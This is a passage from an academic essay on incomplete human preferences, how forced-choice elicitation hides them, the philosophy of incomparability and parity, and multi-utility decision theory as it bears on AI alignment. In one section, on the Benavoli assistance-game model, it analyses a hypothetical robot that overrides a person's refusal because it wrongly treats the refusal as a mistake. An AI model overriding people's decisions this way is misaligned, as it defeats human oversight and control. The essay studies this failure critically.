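| B+ over A | −3 | 13 | 4.2 | Almost always |

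All three pairs are unranked, but the last column doesn't show this. A seems slightly better than B, and improving either option by five points seems to make it the clear choice. A near-tie would produce the same pattern. Sweetening an option therefore can't reveal a gap if the person also has to choose in the follow-up question.

Other parameter values hide the gap differently. With a typical weight of 0.5, the person would pick A half the time, as if the two options were tied. With a strength of 10,000, the person would pick A practically every time, which would look like a firm preference. Consistent answers to forced questions are therefore weak evidence of a complete ranking, because the person may only be breaking deadlocks consistently.

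The gap does leave one trace, because the person's choices get noisier as u1 and u2 disagree more. The person would always choose A over a version of A that scored 0.8 points lower on both, but chooses A over B only 84% of the time, even though A's weighted lead is also 0.8. An analyst who asked each question many times could notice the difference, but it is much harder to see with one answer per pair, and a reward model built on equal noise for all pairs will not capture it.

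Nielsen and Rigotti's data may show signs of such hidden gaps. Participants reversed 14% of their stated preferences when the forced version made them choose between the same two options. The pairs with more reversals were also the ones that other participants more often said they couldn't rank, with correlations of about 0.8 for both reference gambles. If every reversal counts as a hidden gap, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences.

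That figure is surely too high as an estimate of gaps. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often change their choices when they face the same problem again, and that researchers often take this as evidence against stable and complete preferences. But people also make mistakes. Even when one gamble paid more whatever the word turned out to be, Nielsen and Rigotti's participants stated a preference for it only 89% of the time.

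Forced choices also violated transitivity more often than the preferences people stated freely (4.0% of cases against 1.7%). Gaps and ties probably account for only part of the difference, because they were involved in 29% of the forced choices that violated transitivity and 22% of those that did not.

A lemma by Benavoli and colleagues supports the claim that forced choices misdescribe any gaps in people's preferences. This claim is narrower than their conclusion that the current way of aligning AI systems is "flawed from the start". How much the misdescription matters depends on how common the gaps are. Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well for simple gambles. The approximation is likely to be worse when annotators compare two answers to a contested moral question, because each answer can be better in some respects and worse in others.

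### When an assistant should defer

Benavoli and colleagues mainly study what a machine does after it learns from such data. In their model, which extends earlier work on what they call the assistance game, a robot tries to maximize a person's utility. The robot has a proposal that would replace the status quo. It can carry out the proposal, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then accepts the proposal or switches the robot off.

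If a person never makes mistakes, a robot does at least as well by deferring to them as by doing anything else, because the person will pick the better option. If the person does make mistakes and the robot is certain of the person's utilities, deferring is never the best action, because the robot can pick the better option itself. Forcing a person with incomplete preferences to answer makes them look mistaken, which can give an overconfident robot a reason to stop asking.

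Suppose B is the status quo and the robot proposes A. It concludes from the forced choices that A is worth 60.4 and B 59.6, and that the person will wrongly refuse A 16% of the time. Deferring then has an expected value of about 60.27, compared with 60.4 for acting at once. The difference is small, but nothing in the model outweighs it, so the robot overrides a refusal that was not a mistake.

If the person can answer "incomparable", the robot can learn both utility functions. In a simulation, Benavoli and colleagues' method recovered two hidden utilities from 100 choices in which the chooser could keep both options. The robot then treats one action as dominating another only if it does better on both utilities. The person accepts a proposal only if it is better than what they already have. According to the paper's Proposition 5, deferring to a rational person is then never dominated. In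 the example, acting at once yields A, which scores 64 and 56 on the two utilities, while deferring yields B, which scores 56 and 64. Neither action dominates the other, so the robot has no reason to treat the person's refusal as an error.

This is weaker than it may sound, because acting at once isn't dominated either. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot takes no action when its options are incomparable, but that rule for choosing does not follow from the dominance result.

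The proposition also seems to fail for a robot that is unsure of the person's utilities and averages over the possibilities. Suppose the status quo scores 60 on both utilities. The robot thinks its proposal is equally likely to score 70 on u1 and 59 on u2, or 59 on u1 and 70 on u2. Acting at once has an expected score of 64.5 on each. If the robot defers, the person will refuse in both cases because the proposal is worse than the status quo on one utility. Both scores then stay at 60, so deferring is dominated. The proof applies an inequality to each utility separately, as if the person could take the better score on each, but the person must accept or reject the whole proposal.

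The result does hold if the robot compares its actions separately under each possibility, without averaging, because acting at once never beats deferring on both utilities under any one possibility. So "incomparable" answers remove one bad reason for bypassing the person, but whether the robot defers still depends on how it handles its own uncertainty.

### Can people report their own gaps?

All of this assumes that a person who says "I can't rank these" has a gap in their preferences. They may instead mean that the options are tied, or that they are unsure of a ranking they think they have. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people why they had said "I don't know", 75% chose the explanation that they did not know which gamble they preferred, and only 17% said that they did not know how to compare the gambles. The first explanation fits someone who has a preference but can't identify it at least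 as well as it fits someone who has none.

People may also report gaps as ties. Exact ties should be rare, yet Nielsen and Rigotti's participants reported them in 4.5% of comparisons, more often than they reported gaps. In Cettolin and Riedl's experiment, the button for the randomizer was labeled "I am indifferent between the two urns". Half the participants pressed it in several rows, although they can't have been indifferent in all of them if their preferences were transitive. If these participants had gaps, they reported them as indifference when there was no more accurate label.

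Researchers also code the same response differently. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants could select several options from a menu. The choices of nearly 60% of participants fit one of three models of stable preferences well. These models allow for ties, gaps or both, and the recovered preferences typically include real ties. Benavoli and colleagues treat selecting both options as a sign of incomparability, which works in their model only because they assume that exact ties never occur. They also describe a person with a single utility function who would select both of two options too close to tell apart.

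These problems are a reason to ask follow-up questions rather than return to forced choice, which fails to separate the same attitudes and adds false preferences. After a "can't rank" answer, an interviewer can slightly improve each option in turn and ask again, keeping "can't rank" available, which helps identify ties. The interviewer can also ask whether any fact would settle the comparison, which helps identify doubt about the facts. Doubt about one's own preferences is harder to detect, since the person may not know what would resolve it.

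The follow-up takes time, but only for the pairs that people say they can't rank. How the developer uses the answers also matters. Nielsen and Rigotti leave unranked pairs out of their estimate, which makes sense if the aim is to predict choices. If a developer did the same when training a reward model, the model would still score both options, and the scores would hide the gap again.

### Measuring completeness in language models

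Researchers have begun to ask whether language models have complete preferences of their own, and the usual method has the same weakness. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, swapping the order, and required them to name one. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility and some noise. More capable language models answered more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a move towards completeness.

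Larger models answer forced questions more consistently, which matters for predicting what they will do, but this does not establish that they have fewer gaps in their preferences. In the worked case, the person picks A+ over B almost every time and still has no ranking of the two. A language model that always broke deadlocks in the same way would also score as highly decisive. To find out whether larger models have fewer gaps, researchers would need to offer "can't rank" as an answer and check whether small improvements to each option change that answer.

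## Why options are unranked, and what more information or reflection can change

The person in the worked case accepts any weight on family from 0.4 to 0.6, and so has no ranking of A and B. Philosophers have proposed at least five explanations of why options go unranked in cases like this, and the range of weights means something different under each.

| Explanation of the gap | What the range from 0.4 to 0.6 means |
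|---|---|
| Ignorance | One weight is right, but the person doesn't know which |
| Vagueness | The word "better" doesn't pick out one weight |
| Incomparability | No weight is right, and no comparison holds between A and B |
| Parity | No weight is right, but A and B still compare, in a fourth way |
| Permissible rankings | The person may reasonably adopt any weight in the range |

The person could give an interviewer the same answers in all five cases. A system that idealizes the person's values has to work out what would happen if the person knew everything relevant and reasoned without mistakes, and the explanations differ on this. Most of the explanations concern which option is better, not which one somebody prefers, but they still bear on preferences because an idealized person's preferences should presumably fit any facts about what is better.

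### Ignorance of a ranking that exists

The simplest account is that A is better than B, worse, or exactly as good, and the person doesn't know which. Suppose the right weight on family is 0.53. A then beats B by 2.4 points, but a person who knows only that the weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6 can't tell. They couldn't rank A+ against B either, although A+ beats B by 7.4 points. So if a small improvement doesn't settle the comparison, that isn't evidence against this account.

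One argument that a ranking must exist comes from language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values reports the view that every comparative, such as "taller" or "better", guarantees that one of any two things is at least as tall, or as good, as the other. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, reply with an imaginary society in which people's standing depends only on the family tree. Ancestors stand higher than their descendants, and people with the same ancestors stand equally high. Two cousins are then unranked relative to each other, even though no facts are unknown and nothing about the case is vague.

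Hájek and Rabinowicz allow that the claim may be true of actual languages, in which case their own use of "better" is technical. This doesn't matter much for a designer, because a rule of grammar might guarantee that A and B have a ranking, but the designer couldn't learn the ranking from it.

The missing knowledge could be an ordinary fact, such as how many evenings a job would take up. Or the person may know all such facts and still not know the right weight. Epistemicists think something similar about vague words. They hold that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and that we can't find out what it is.

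It is hard to see what would make 0.53 the right weight and 0.52 the wrong one. If the question is what this person cares about, the obvious place to look is their own attitudes, but those don't select a weight. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) finds Chang's arguments against the ignorance account convincing. Derek Parfit thought that many comparisons are imprecise and that the imprecision "is part of what we would know if we knew the full facts" (quoted in the encyclopedia).

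Full information closes a gap in someone's preferences if the gap comes from ignorance of ordinary facts, as it did when Fred wanted the diamond. But if the missing fact is a boundary that nobody can discover, the gap remains even after a system tells the person everything anyone could find out. A system that filled the gap with 0.53 would be guessing, even if it happened to be right.

### Vagueness in "better"

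Other philosophers accept that "better" is vague but don't think it has a hidden boundary. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and for others it is neither true nor false that they are bald. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that A is better than B. On this account, A is still either better than B, worse than B or equally good, but there is no truth about which. If the two were incommensurable, all three claims would be false.

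The encyclopedia argues for this account on the grounds that everyone already accepts vagueness, and if vagueness can explain the hard cases, we don't need anything more mysterious. We can't settle the matter by sweetening an option because, as Nicolas Espinoza pointed out in *The small improvement argument*, sweetening doesn't distinguish vagueness from incomparability.

John Broome makes a much stronger claim, that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His argument depends on his collapsing principle, which Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, sets out for comparatives in general. Applied to "better", the principle is that if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y.

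An example shows how this would exclude incommensurability. Adding 8.5 points to both of A's scores gives an option, A\*, that beats B on every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 but loses by 0.3 points if family has a weight of 0.39. A real person's range would probably have a blurred edge, so it may be indeterminate whether 0.39 is acceptable. If so, it is also indeterminate whether A\* is better than B. But it is clearly false that B is better than A\*, because A\* wins on almost every weight. The collapsing principle therefore implies that A\* is better than B.

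The same reasoning applies wherever the boundary is vague. If some options are definitely incommensurable with B, the group of such options must have a sharp boundary. Broome thinks the group obviously has no such boundary, and concludes that no option is definitely incommensurable with B. On his view, for every option in the middle, it is indeterminate whether it is better than B.

The weak point is the collapsing principle. Gustafsson imagines two prospective cavaliers who are identical except that one clearly isn't bald and the other is borderline bald. Baldness counts against a cavalier. The borderline man is certainly not better, so the principle implies that the other man is better. But the only relevant difference between them may not exist, so it should be indeterminate whether the other man is better.

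Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* goes further and argues that the principle leads to contradictions if there are any borderline cases. In one example, a traveller likes large countries, and Ireland, France and China are equally good destinations apart from their size. France is a borderline case of a large country. The principle implies that France is better than Ireland, which seems to require that France is large, and that China is better than France, which seems to require that France isn't large. Gustafsson replies that being borderline large might be enough to make France better than a country that is clearly not large. The principle would then be consistent, though Gustafsson still finds it implausible.

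*Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015) defends a strategy that deals with most objections, but concludes that the debate seems headed for a stalemate unless someone finds a better argument for the principle. Broome has therefore probably not shown that incommensurability is impossible. Vagueness could still explain many gaps, including the one between A and B.

If two options are unranked because the standard for comparing them is vague, more information about them won't help, just as counting hairs doesn't settle a borderline case of baldness. The person choosing could decide to give family a weight of exactly 0.55 from now on. This would make the comparison precise by adopting a new standard, and the old one allowed a weight of 0.45 equally well.

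### Incomparability

Raz thinks that in some hard cases no comparison holds between the options. Options that serve different values can often be compared, so a difference in values can't fully explain why no comparison holds in these cases.

The encyclopedia describes another of Raz's arguments, in which someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks this is partly because they judge that companionship and money can't be compared. He doesn't think companionship is worth more, because then anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason. He thinks a "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations". People who see companionship and money as comparable may live well in other ways, but in his view they aren't capable of that kind of companionship.

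Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The argument also fits marriage and friendship much better than a choice between law and the clarinet. In the worked case, the person would accept a large enough gain in family life as compensation for less public service, so refusing to compare the two is clearly no part of what this person values about either. Some amounts of the two could still be incomparable, since Raz allows that a large amount of one good can be better than some amount of another even when a smaller amount is incomparable with it.

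The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a different reason for leaving options unranked: comparing them may serve no purpose. Someone who could save a dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ordinarily think about what they owe each person, not which relationship has more value overall. Chang replies that people sometimes do need to make the comparisons Anderson calls pointless. That reply gives less support to a system that assigns a number to every option, because most of the system's comparisons will never matter to anyone.

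If Raz is right, full information would not settle how to rank money against time with a spouse, and completing the ranking could do real damage. A complete ranking would either imply a price for a month apart or put one of the two beyond any trade. On Raz's view, a person who came to accept either kind of ranking would have lost the attitude that made the relationship possible. A system that idealized the person in this way would remove something they value and count that as an improvement in their reasoning.

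### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang thinks many options that Raz would call incomparable are instead on a par. This matters to Chang, who thinks a choice is justified only if some comparison between the options supports it.

The main argument for parity is the chaining argument. Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, is clearly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last in one respect, could connect Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that such a small difference can't make two comparable artists incomparable. If so, every sculptor in the series is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they aren't equally creative either, because a slight improvement to one wouldn't make him more creative than the other. They must therefore compare in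 a fourth way, which Chang calls parity.

*Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (Boot 2008) examines a version very close to the worked case, with two careers, one better paid and the other more pleasant. In the worked case, an option that starts at 20 on family and 40 on public service can gain one family point at a time until it becomes A. B is better on every acceptable weighting up to a family score of 66. One more point makes the pair unranked, because the option then beats B on u1 by 56.2 to 56 but still loses on u2.

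Chang could say that the pair has only moved from "worse" to "on a par", and so is still comparable. The numbers are consistent with this but don't support it. It has to rest on the principle that small differences can't destroy comparability, but Boot argues that small differences can add up to a more important kind of change.

While the family score is below 40, B is better on both values, so the person doesn't have to weigh one against the other. Above 40 the person does, and Chang and Raz disagree about whether such a trade-off is possible. Chang therefore restricts the principle to comparisons that already involve a trade-off. Boot replies that someone can ignore a trivial advantage, such as a few cents of salary, without weighing it against anything, but that this stops being possible as the advantage grows. Even if the early comparisons involve real weighing, later steps lead from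 a choice that reason settles to one that it doesn't. Several philosophers, including Raz, take that change as a sign of incomparability.

In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson raises a different worry, that the argument is a sorites, which uses many tiny steps to reach an absurd conclusion. For example, someone with £1 isn't rich, and one more pound never makes anyone rich, so someone with a million pounds isn't rich. Chang anticipated this and argued that Mozart and Michelangelo aren't a borderline case of "more creative". Elson accepts this for the sake of argument, but points out that "comparable with Mozart" could still be vague. The small-difference principle would then seem true for the same reason as the principle about pounds. If "comparable with Mozart" instead has a sharp boundary, the small-difference principle contradicts that view from the start, so the argument depends entirely on defending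 the principle and the chain adds nothing.

The chaining argument no longer looks like a proof that parity exists, but Elson doesn't claim to have shown that the argument is definitely a sorites or that parity is impossible.

Boot also argues that parity would change nothing in practice. Whether two options are on a par or incomparable in Raz's sense, a person may reasonably choose either, and it still matters which one they get. This seems right about filling gaps. A fully informed person might learn that A and B are on a par, which is more than knowing they are unranked, but a designer would have no more reason than before to put A first.

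### Several permissible rankings

Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, explains all these relations by the preferences that a reasonable person familiar with both options may have. One option is better if such a person ought to prefer it. The two are equally good if the person ought to be indifferent. They are on a par if the person may prefer the first and may also prefer the second. They are incomparable only if the person may neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent. Rabinowicz is unsure whether options of the same kind are ever incomparable in this sense, but suggests tragic cases, such as a parent who must choose which child to save.

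This account has the advantage of explaining why two people can know the same facts, reason equally well and still prefer different careers. Hájek and Rabinowicz attribute the disagreement to how people weigh what each career offers. When options do well in different respects, there is often a range of reasonable ways to weigh those respects, and each produces its own ranking.

They add that options can be closer to or further from being ranked, depending on what share of the permissible rankings agree. Einstein and Bach may be incommensurable in genius, but it is somewhat easier to rank Einstein above Chopin, easier still to rank him above Schumann, and obvious that he was a greater genius than Salieri. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 counts equally, half the permissible rankings favour A over B, while about 81% favour A+ over B.

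On this account A+ is not better than B, because some permissible rankings put B first, so the 81% is not the probability that A+ is better. Hájek and Rabinowicz think people often confuse "almost better" with "better". They describe a series in which each option is almost better than the one before, yet every permissible ranking puts the last option below the first. A system that treated a large majority of rankings as a preference could therefore lead a person, one step at a time, to something clearly worse.

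The account depends on a prior judgment about which rankings are permissible, and there may be no neutral way to make that judgment. Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that they choose the importance of each ranking to fit the comparisons they already accept. The account also risks circularity, because if preferring A just is judging that A is better, we can't explain "better" by what people ought to prefer. Rabinowicz avoids this by treating a preference as a disposition to make a reasoned choice. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, object that Hájek and Rabinowicz's proposal solves its main problem, a paradox about the value of large populations, only "at great cost". But this objection concerns a particular use of the theory and has less bearing on careers.

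Hájek and Rabinowicz admit that they can't conclusively rule out the vagueness account, which can use the same mathematics with a different interpretation. The vagueness account and their own could both be true, since it may be vague which rankings are permissible.

An idealized, fully informed person may come to prefer A to B without making any mistake, and may equally well come to prefer B to A. The person is then free to complete the ranking. If a system completes it for them, that can't be justified as a correction, because leaving the pair unranked or ranking it the other way needn't have been an error.

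### Facts, errors and new values

Reflection can change a person's ranking in at least three ways, which support different claims about what the person valued before reflecting.

Suppose the person learns that the public service post in B will soon lose much of its budget, so that B scores 60 on public service, not 80. B's totals fall to 48 and 52 against A's 64 and 56, and the person now prefers A. Their values haven't changed. They always preferred options like A to options with B's corrected scores, but they were wrong about how B scored on public service.

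Learning new facts can also create gaps in a person's preferences. If the person had started with the lower estimate, they would have preferred A, and learning that the post would keep its budget would have left them with no ranking. Someone who finds one career obviously better may not have heard what is good about the other. So we have no reason to expect idealizing a person's preferences to make them more complete, and a system shouldn't use the number of remaining gaps to measure how much idealizing it still has to do.

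Sometimes the person has made an error of reasoning by overlooking a ranking that follows from what they already believe. For example, they may have turned down a promotion that offered ten more points of public service but ten fewer points of family life, and firmly believe they were right. That judgment makes sense only if family has a weight above 0.5. If the same weights apply to the choice between A and B, then A is better.

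Even here, the person can correct the inconsistency in more than one way. They could keep the judgment about the promotion and conclude that A is better, or they could decide that turning it down wasn't so clearly right and leave the gap in their ranking.

Finally, the person may form a new value. After a year looking after a parent, they might give family a weight of at least 0.55, and so prefer A. They need not have been mistaken before. People commonly change in this way, often for the better, but the person did not prefer A before the change.

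Facts about the options can correct their scores, but they don't by themselves determine the weights. Once the scores are right, any remaining gap in the ranking depends on how much family counts relative to public service, and more facts about the two careers may not close it.

### When the order of reflection matters

Suppose a system simulates two copies of the person, and each reads the same hundred memoirs in a different order. One copy starts with memoirs by people who cared for dying parents, and the other with memoirs by doctors in public hospitals. The early books affect how each copy understands the later ones. The first copy ends up giving family a weight of 0.55 and prefers A, while the second gives it 0.45 and prefers B. They have the same information, and neither has made an obvious mistake.

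If there is one right weight, at least one copy is wrong, and the system needs a reason to trust one reading order over the other. But many people think a person's true values are just whatever that person would value after ideal reflection. On that view, there is no further standard by which either copy is mistaken. The natural conclusion is that the person's values and the facts don't together determine a ranking of A and B, and that each copy's ranking also depended on the order in which it read the books.

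Asking the copies which order was better won't help much, because each will tend to approve of the process that led to its current values, as a brainwashed person would. The person's own wishes about how to reflect have a better claim to authority, but the person may have no view about which books to read first. They may also be torn between ways of reflecting, which would be another gap in their preferences. Or they might choose a method that keeps them from ever learning something they would have wanted to know.

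A more cautious system would keep only the rankings that all reasonable orders of reflection produce. Both copies prefer A+ to A, so the system can keep that preference and leave A and B unranked. Yudkowsky's proposal to act only where extrapolated wishes converge is similar, though it concerns agreement across humanity. The system still has to decide which orders are reasonable, which is partly a value judgment.

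If many different orders led to the same weight, that would be some evidence that the person's values favour A in a way they hadn't noticed. But the orders could agree for a bad reason, such as a very persuasive book that appears in all of them.

### A check on filled gaps

A system could count a new ranking of previously unranked options as a discovery only if it can name the fact or reason that produced the ranking. The person must have missed or misjudged that fact or reason, and the options should become unranked again without it.

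For A and B, the budget cut passes because the system can identify what changed, and the options become unranked again if the budget is restored. The argument from the promotion also passes if the person stands by the earlier judgment once they see what it implies. "On reflection, you would give family a weight of 0.55" fails because it only restates the new ranking in numbers. "A is better for your family" is true and important, but it also fails because A's 40-point lead on family was already in the scores when the person couldn't rank the options. The year of caring for a parent explains why the ranking changed but doesn't show that the earlier attitude was mistaken, so the system should record a new value.

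The check can be too easy to pass. When a capable system tries to justify a ranking, it will usually find a true and relevant fact that supports it, and could have found another for the opposite ranking. It helps to have the system argue for the opposite ranking with equal effort and see whether the case is just as good. But this doesn't catch everything, since the system also chooses which facts to look for.

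The check can also be too strict. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before being able to say what has changed. Someone who spends a month in each job may also learn something real that they can't put into words, and the check would wrongly treat it as a new value. We can test the nurse's judgment by waiting to see what happens to the patient, but there may be no later event that shows whether the person trying the jobs was right about how much family matters.

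A discovery about one's values is hardest to tell from a change in them when someone grasps more vividly what they already knew. A person may know that a clinic treats four thousand patients a year, then meet a few of them and decide that public service matters more than they had thought. They might say that they had never really understood the number, which would make this a discovery. Or the patients they happened to meet might have moved them, and an afternoon with their own children would have moved them the other way. Their account is evidence, but it comes from someone whose values may already have changed.

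## How to record incomplete preferences without a single utility function

If a gap in a person's preferences remains after they have learned the facts and corrected their mistakes, a system that preserves the gap needs a way to record it. A single utility function can't do this, but two can. In the worked case, u1 and u2 together determine every preference the person has, and they rank the options differently wherever the person has none. Economists have worked out when such a record exists and how much of it the person's preferences determine.

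### Keeping one function

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept a single utility function but with weaker requirements. The function must give a higher expected utility to a lottery the person prefers, and the same expected utility to two lotteries between which the person is indifferent. But it can also give one lottery a higher expected utility than another when the person neither prefers it nor is indifferent between the two.

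In the worked case, each completion with a fixed weight provides a function of Aumann's kind. With a weight of 0.5, A+ scores 65, while A and B both score 60. The person prefers A+ to A but has no ranking of A+ and B, and one can't tell this from the scores. The same function would suit someone who accepts only weights from 0.49 to 0.51 and therefore prefers A+ to B. This is why Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok object that one can't recover a person's preferences from such a function.

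The function is still useful for making choices. The option with the highest expected utility is always maximal, because anything the person preferred to it would have scored higher. A system that needs only one acceptable action can choose that option, but an adviser who wants to show the person every acceptable option must also find any others. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, makes a similar point about economists, who often need to know everything an undecided person might choose.

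Aumann (1964) corrected *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, reporting that one of its theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as u1 and u2 do here, or under a stronger form of continuity.

### The multi-utility theorem

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok replace the single function with a set. Their theorem covers lotteries over a compact set of outcomes, such as any finite list, or all sums of money between two fixed limits. It has three conditions:

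- The person weakly prefers every lottery to itself, and weak preference is transitive.
- Independence holds, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
- Continuity: if the person weakly prefers each lottery in one sequence to its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, the person also weakly prefers the first limit to the second.

A person's preferences meet these conditions exactly when some set U of continuous utility functions reproduces them by this rule for comparing any two lotteries, p and q:

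p ≽ q exactly when EU(p, u) ≥ EU(q, u) for each function u in U.

Here EU(p, u) is the expected utility of lottery p under u. The person has a gap when some function in U ranks p higher and another ranks q higher.

This works partly for a geometric reason. Moving from q to p shifts probability from some outcomes to others. Given independence and continuity, whether a shift is an improvement doesn't depend on its size or on the lottery it starts from. Given transitivity, two improvements together make another improvement. The improving shifts therefore form a cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is the overlap of half-spaces, each lying on one side of a flat surface and corresponding to one utility function. If the person's preferences are complete, then for every shift, either it or its reverse is at least weakly an improvement. The cone is then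 so wide that a single utility function describes it, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok left open how far the theorem extends beyond compact sets of outcomes. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, answered the question for lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes. With a suitable form of continuity, the theorem holds if all the outcomes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it can fail if there are too many to number. A system that describes each outcome in a finite piece of text should stay within this limit, because all such texts can be numbered.

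### What the person's preferences do not settle

In the classical theorem, a person's preferences fix the utility function except for its zero point and unit. They leave more room for variation when a set of functions represents them. One can rescale any member by a positive number, add a constant to it, or add weighted averages of existing members to the set without changing the preferences represented. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok prove that essentially no other changes preserve the preferences. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when, together with the constant functions, they generate the same closed cone.

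So the set containing only u1 and u2 represents the same preferences as the set containing every weighting from 0.4 to 0.6. We therefore can't judge how undecided the person is by counting the functions in a set. The preferences also don't determine a single average. If we average u1 and u2, A and B tie. If we first multiply u1 by ten, which doesn't change the preferences it represents, the average gives family a weight of about 0.58 and ranks A above B. A designer who fills gaps by averaging has to choose how to scale the functions, and can't base that choice on the person's preferences.

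The theorem is about gaps in what people value. The economist Truman Bewley's earlier theory, from 1986, uses one utility function and a set of probabilities to represent gaps in what they believe. Suppose someone gives family and public service equal weight, but the post in B might expand, raising its public service score to 100, or shrink, lowering it to 60. B's total is then 70 or 50. If the person thinks the chance of expansion is somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6, B's expected total runs from 58 to 62, and they can't rank it against A's 60. News about the post could close this gap, but it would not change a range of acceptable weights. A system should therefore store the ranges of probabilities and weights separately, so that it can identify when to look for more information.

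Evren notes that a planner could use a set of utility functions for a person whose preferences are complete but whom the planner doesn't know well. The mathematics is the same as for incomplete preferences, so the system also needs to record why it has more than one function.

### Two rules for choosing

Suppose the person must choose one of A, B and D. D scores 58 on every weighting, while A and B each score 64 on one of u1 and u2 and 56 on the other. The person prefers neither A nor B to D, so D is maximal. But when family has weight w, A scores 40 + 40w and B scores 80 − 40w. The higher of these is always at least 60, so D is not the best option under any weighting the person accepts.

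*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, discusses a case with the same structure. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.4 regardless. The event's probability is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Neither bet beats the safe option at every probability in that range, but at each probability at least one of them has an expected value of 0.5 or more. The paper compares maximality with E-admissibility, which accepts an option only if it is best under at least one probability in the range. It also considers a worst-case rule, which picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

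| Rule | Acceptable choices from A, B and D |
|---|---|
| Maximality | A, B and D |
| E-admissibility | A and B |
| Worst case | D |

The worst-case rule makes sense for Bewley's kind of gap, where all the numbers come from one utility function, but it doesn't carry over easily to a set of utility functions. Adding ten points to every value of u2 changes none of the person's preferences, but A then has the highest minimum, at 64, and the rule picks A instead of D. Maximality and E-admissibility don't have this problem, provided that E-admissibility counts all the weightings in the range. If it counted only u1 and u2, it would exclude an option scoring 61 on both values, which would be best when the weight is close to 0.5 but not under u1 or u2.

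The main argument for E-admissibility is that the person could toss a fair coin between A and B. The toss has an expected score of 60 on both u1 and u2, so the person prefers it to D. Schervish and colleagues prove more generally that if an option is not best under any probability in a closed set, some mixture of the options that are sometimes best beats it under every probability in the set. Evren proves a similar result for sets of utilities, and illustrates it with an academic booking dinner for a guest who may prefer meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant is good at meat, another is good at vegetarian dishes, and a third offers both at a lower quality. Picking one of the first two at random may be better than booking the third.

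E-admissibility also means that a single consistent ranking supports whatever the person chooses. Heller (2012), in *Justifiable choice*, calls such rankings justifications and shows that a condition characterizes this way of choosing. The person must be willing to choose an option unless it is worse than every mixture of the options they do choose.

The case for maximality starts from the fact that the person had no better option than D. The toss has better prospects than D, but it leaves them with A or B, and they prefer neither to D. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, find it very plausible that rationality requires choosing a maximal option when outcomes are certain. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, says the further claim that any maximal option is permissible is fairly commonly accepted, but rejects it because of the sequences of choices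 it allows.

Maximality is also easier to apply because it requires only comparisons between pairs, which are not always enough for E-admissibility. Schervish and colleagues construct a choice among three options in which the acceptability of one depends on whether the set of probabilities includes a single point at its edge. No comparison between two options can determine whether the set includes that point.

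If the person would be willing to toss a coin, the toss seems to deserve more weight than these considerations. Someone who accepts independence, as the multi-utility theorem assumes, is committed to preferring the toss to D. If they still like D for its balance, balance is probably a third value that the scores have left out. But people are not always willing to leave a choice to chance. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, cites Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother, as a case where tossing a coin seems unfitting. A system that removed D from such a person's list because of the toss would be rejecting D for an alternative they would refuse.

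### Why standard optimizers miss gaps

Wang is mainly concerned with whether AI agents can recognize such choices at all. Agents with several objectives usually handle them in one of two ways. The planner in a self-driving car typically adds up weighted scores for objectives such as safety, comfort and progress, and picks the path with the best total. Other systems compute a Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers, plotted the trade-offs between deaths, fairness across regions and transport distance, and left the choice among the remaining policies to others.

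Wang argues that neither a weighted sum nor a Pareto front can distinguish incomparability from indifference. A weighted sum assumes that preferences are complete. A Pareto front doesn't, but three apples and four oranges may be on the same front as one apple and seven oranges whether the person is indifferent between the bundles or can't rank them. The front can also include both options when the preference is obvious, as between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

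The worked case shows both failures. Option G scores 90 on family and 39 on public service. The person prefers G to A because G gains ten points on one value and loses only one point on the other.

| Pair | Person's attitude | Weighted sum (0.5 each) | Pareto front | u1 and u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Gap | Tie | Keeps both | Disagree |
| A and a copy of A | Indifference | Tie | Keeps both | Both tie |
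| A and G | Prefers G | G wins | Keeps both | Both favour G |

Wang also considers policy entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads probability over its actions. An agent might give two actions equal probability because they are equally good or because it lacks information, so high entropy doesn't identify a gap in its preferences either.

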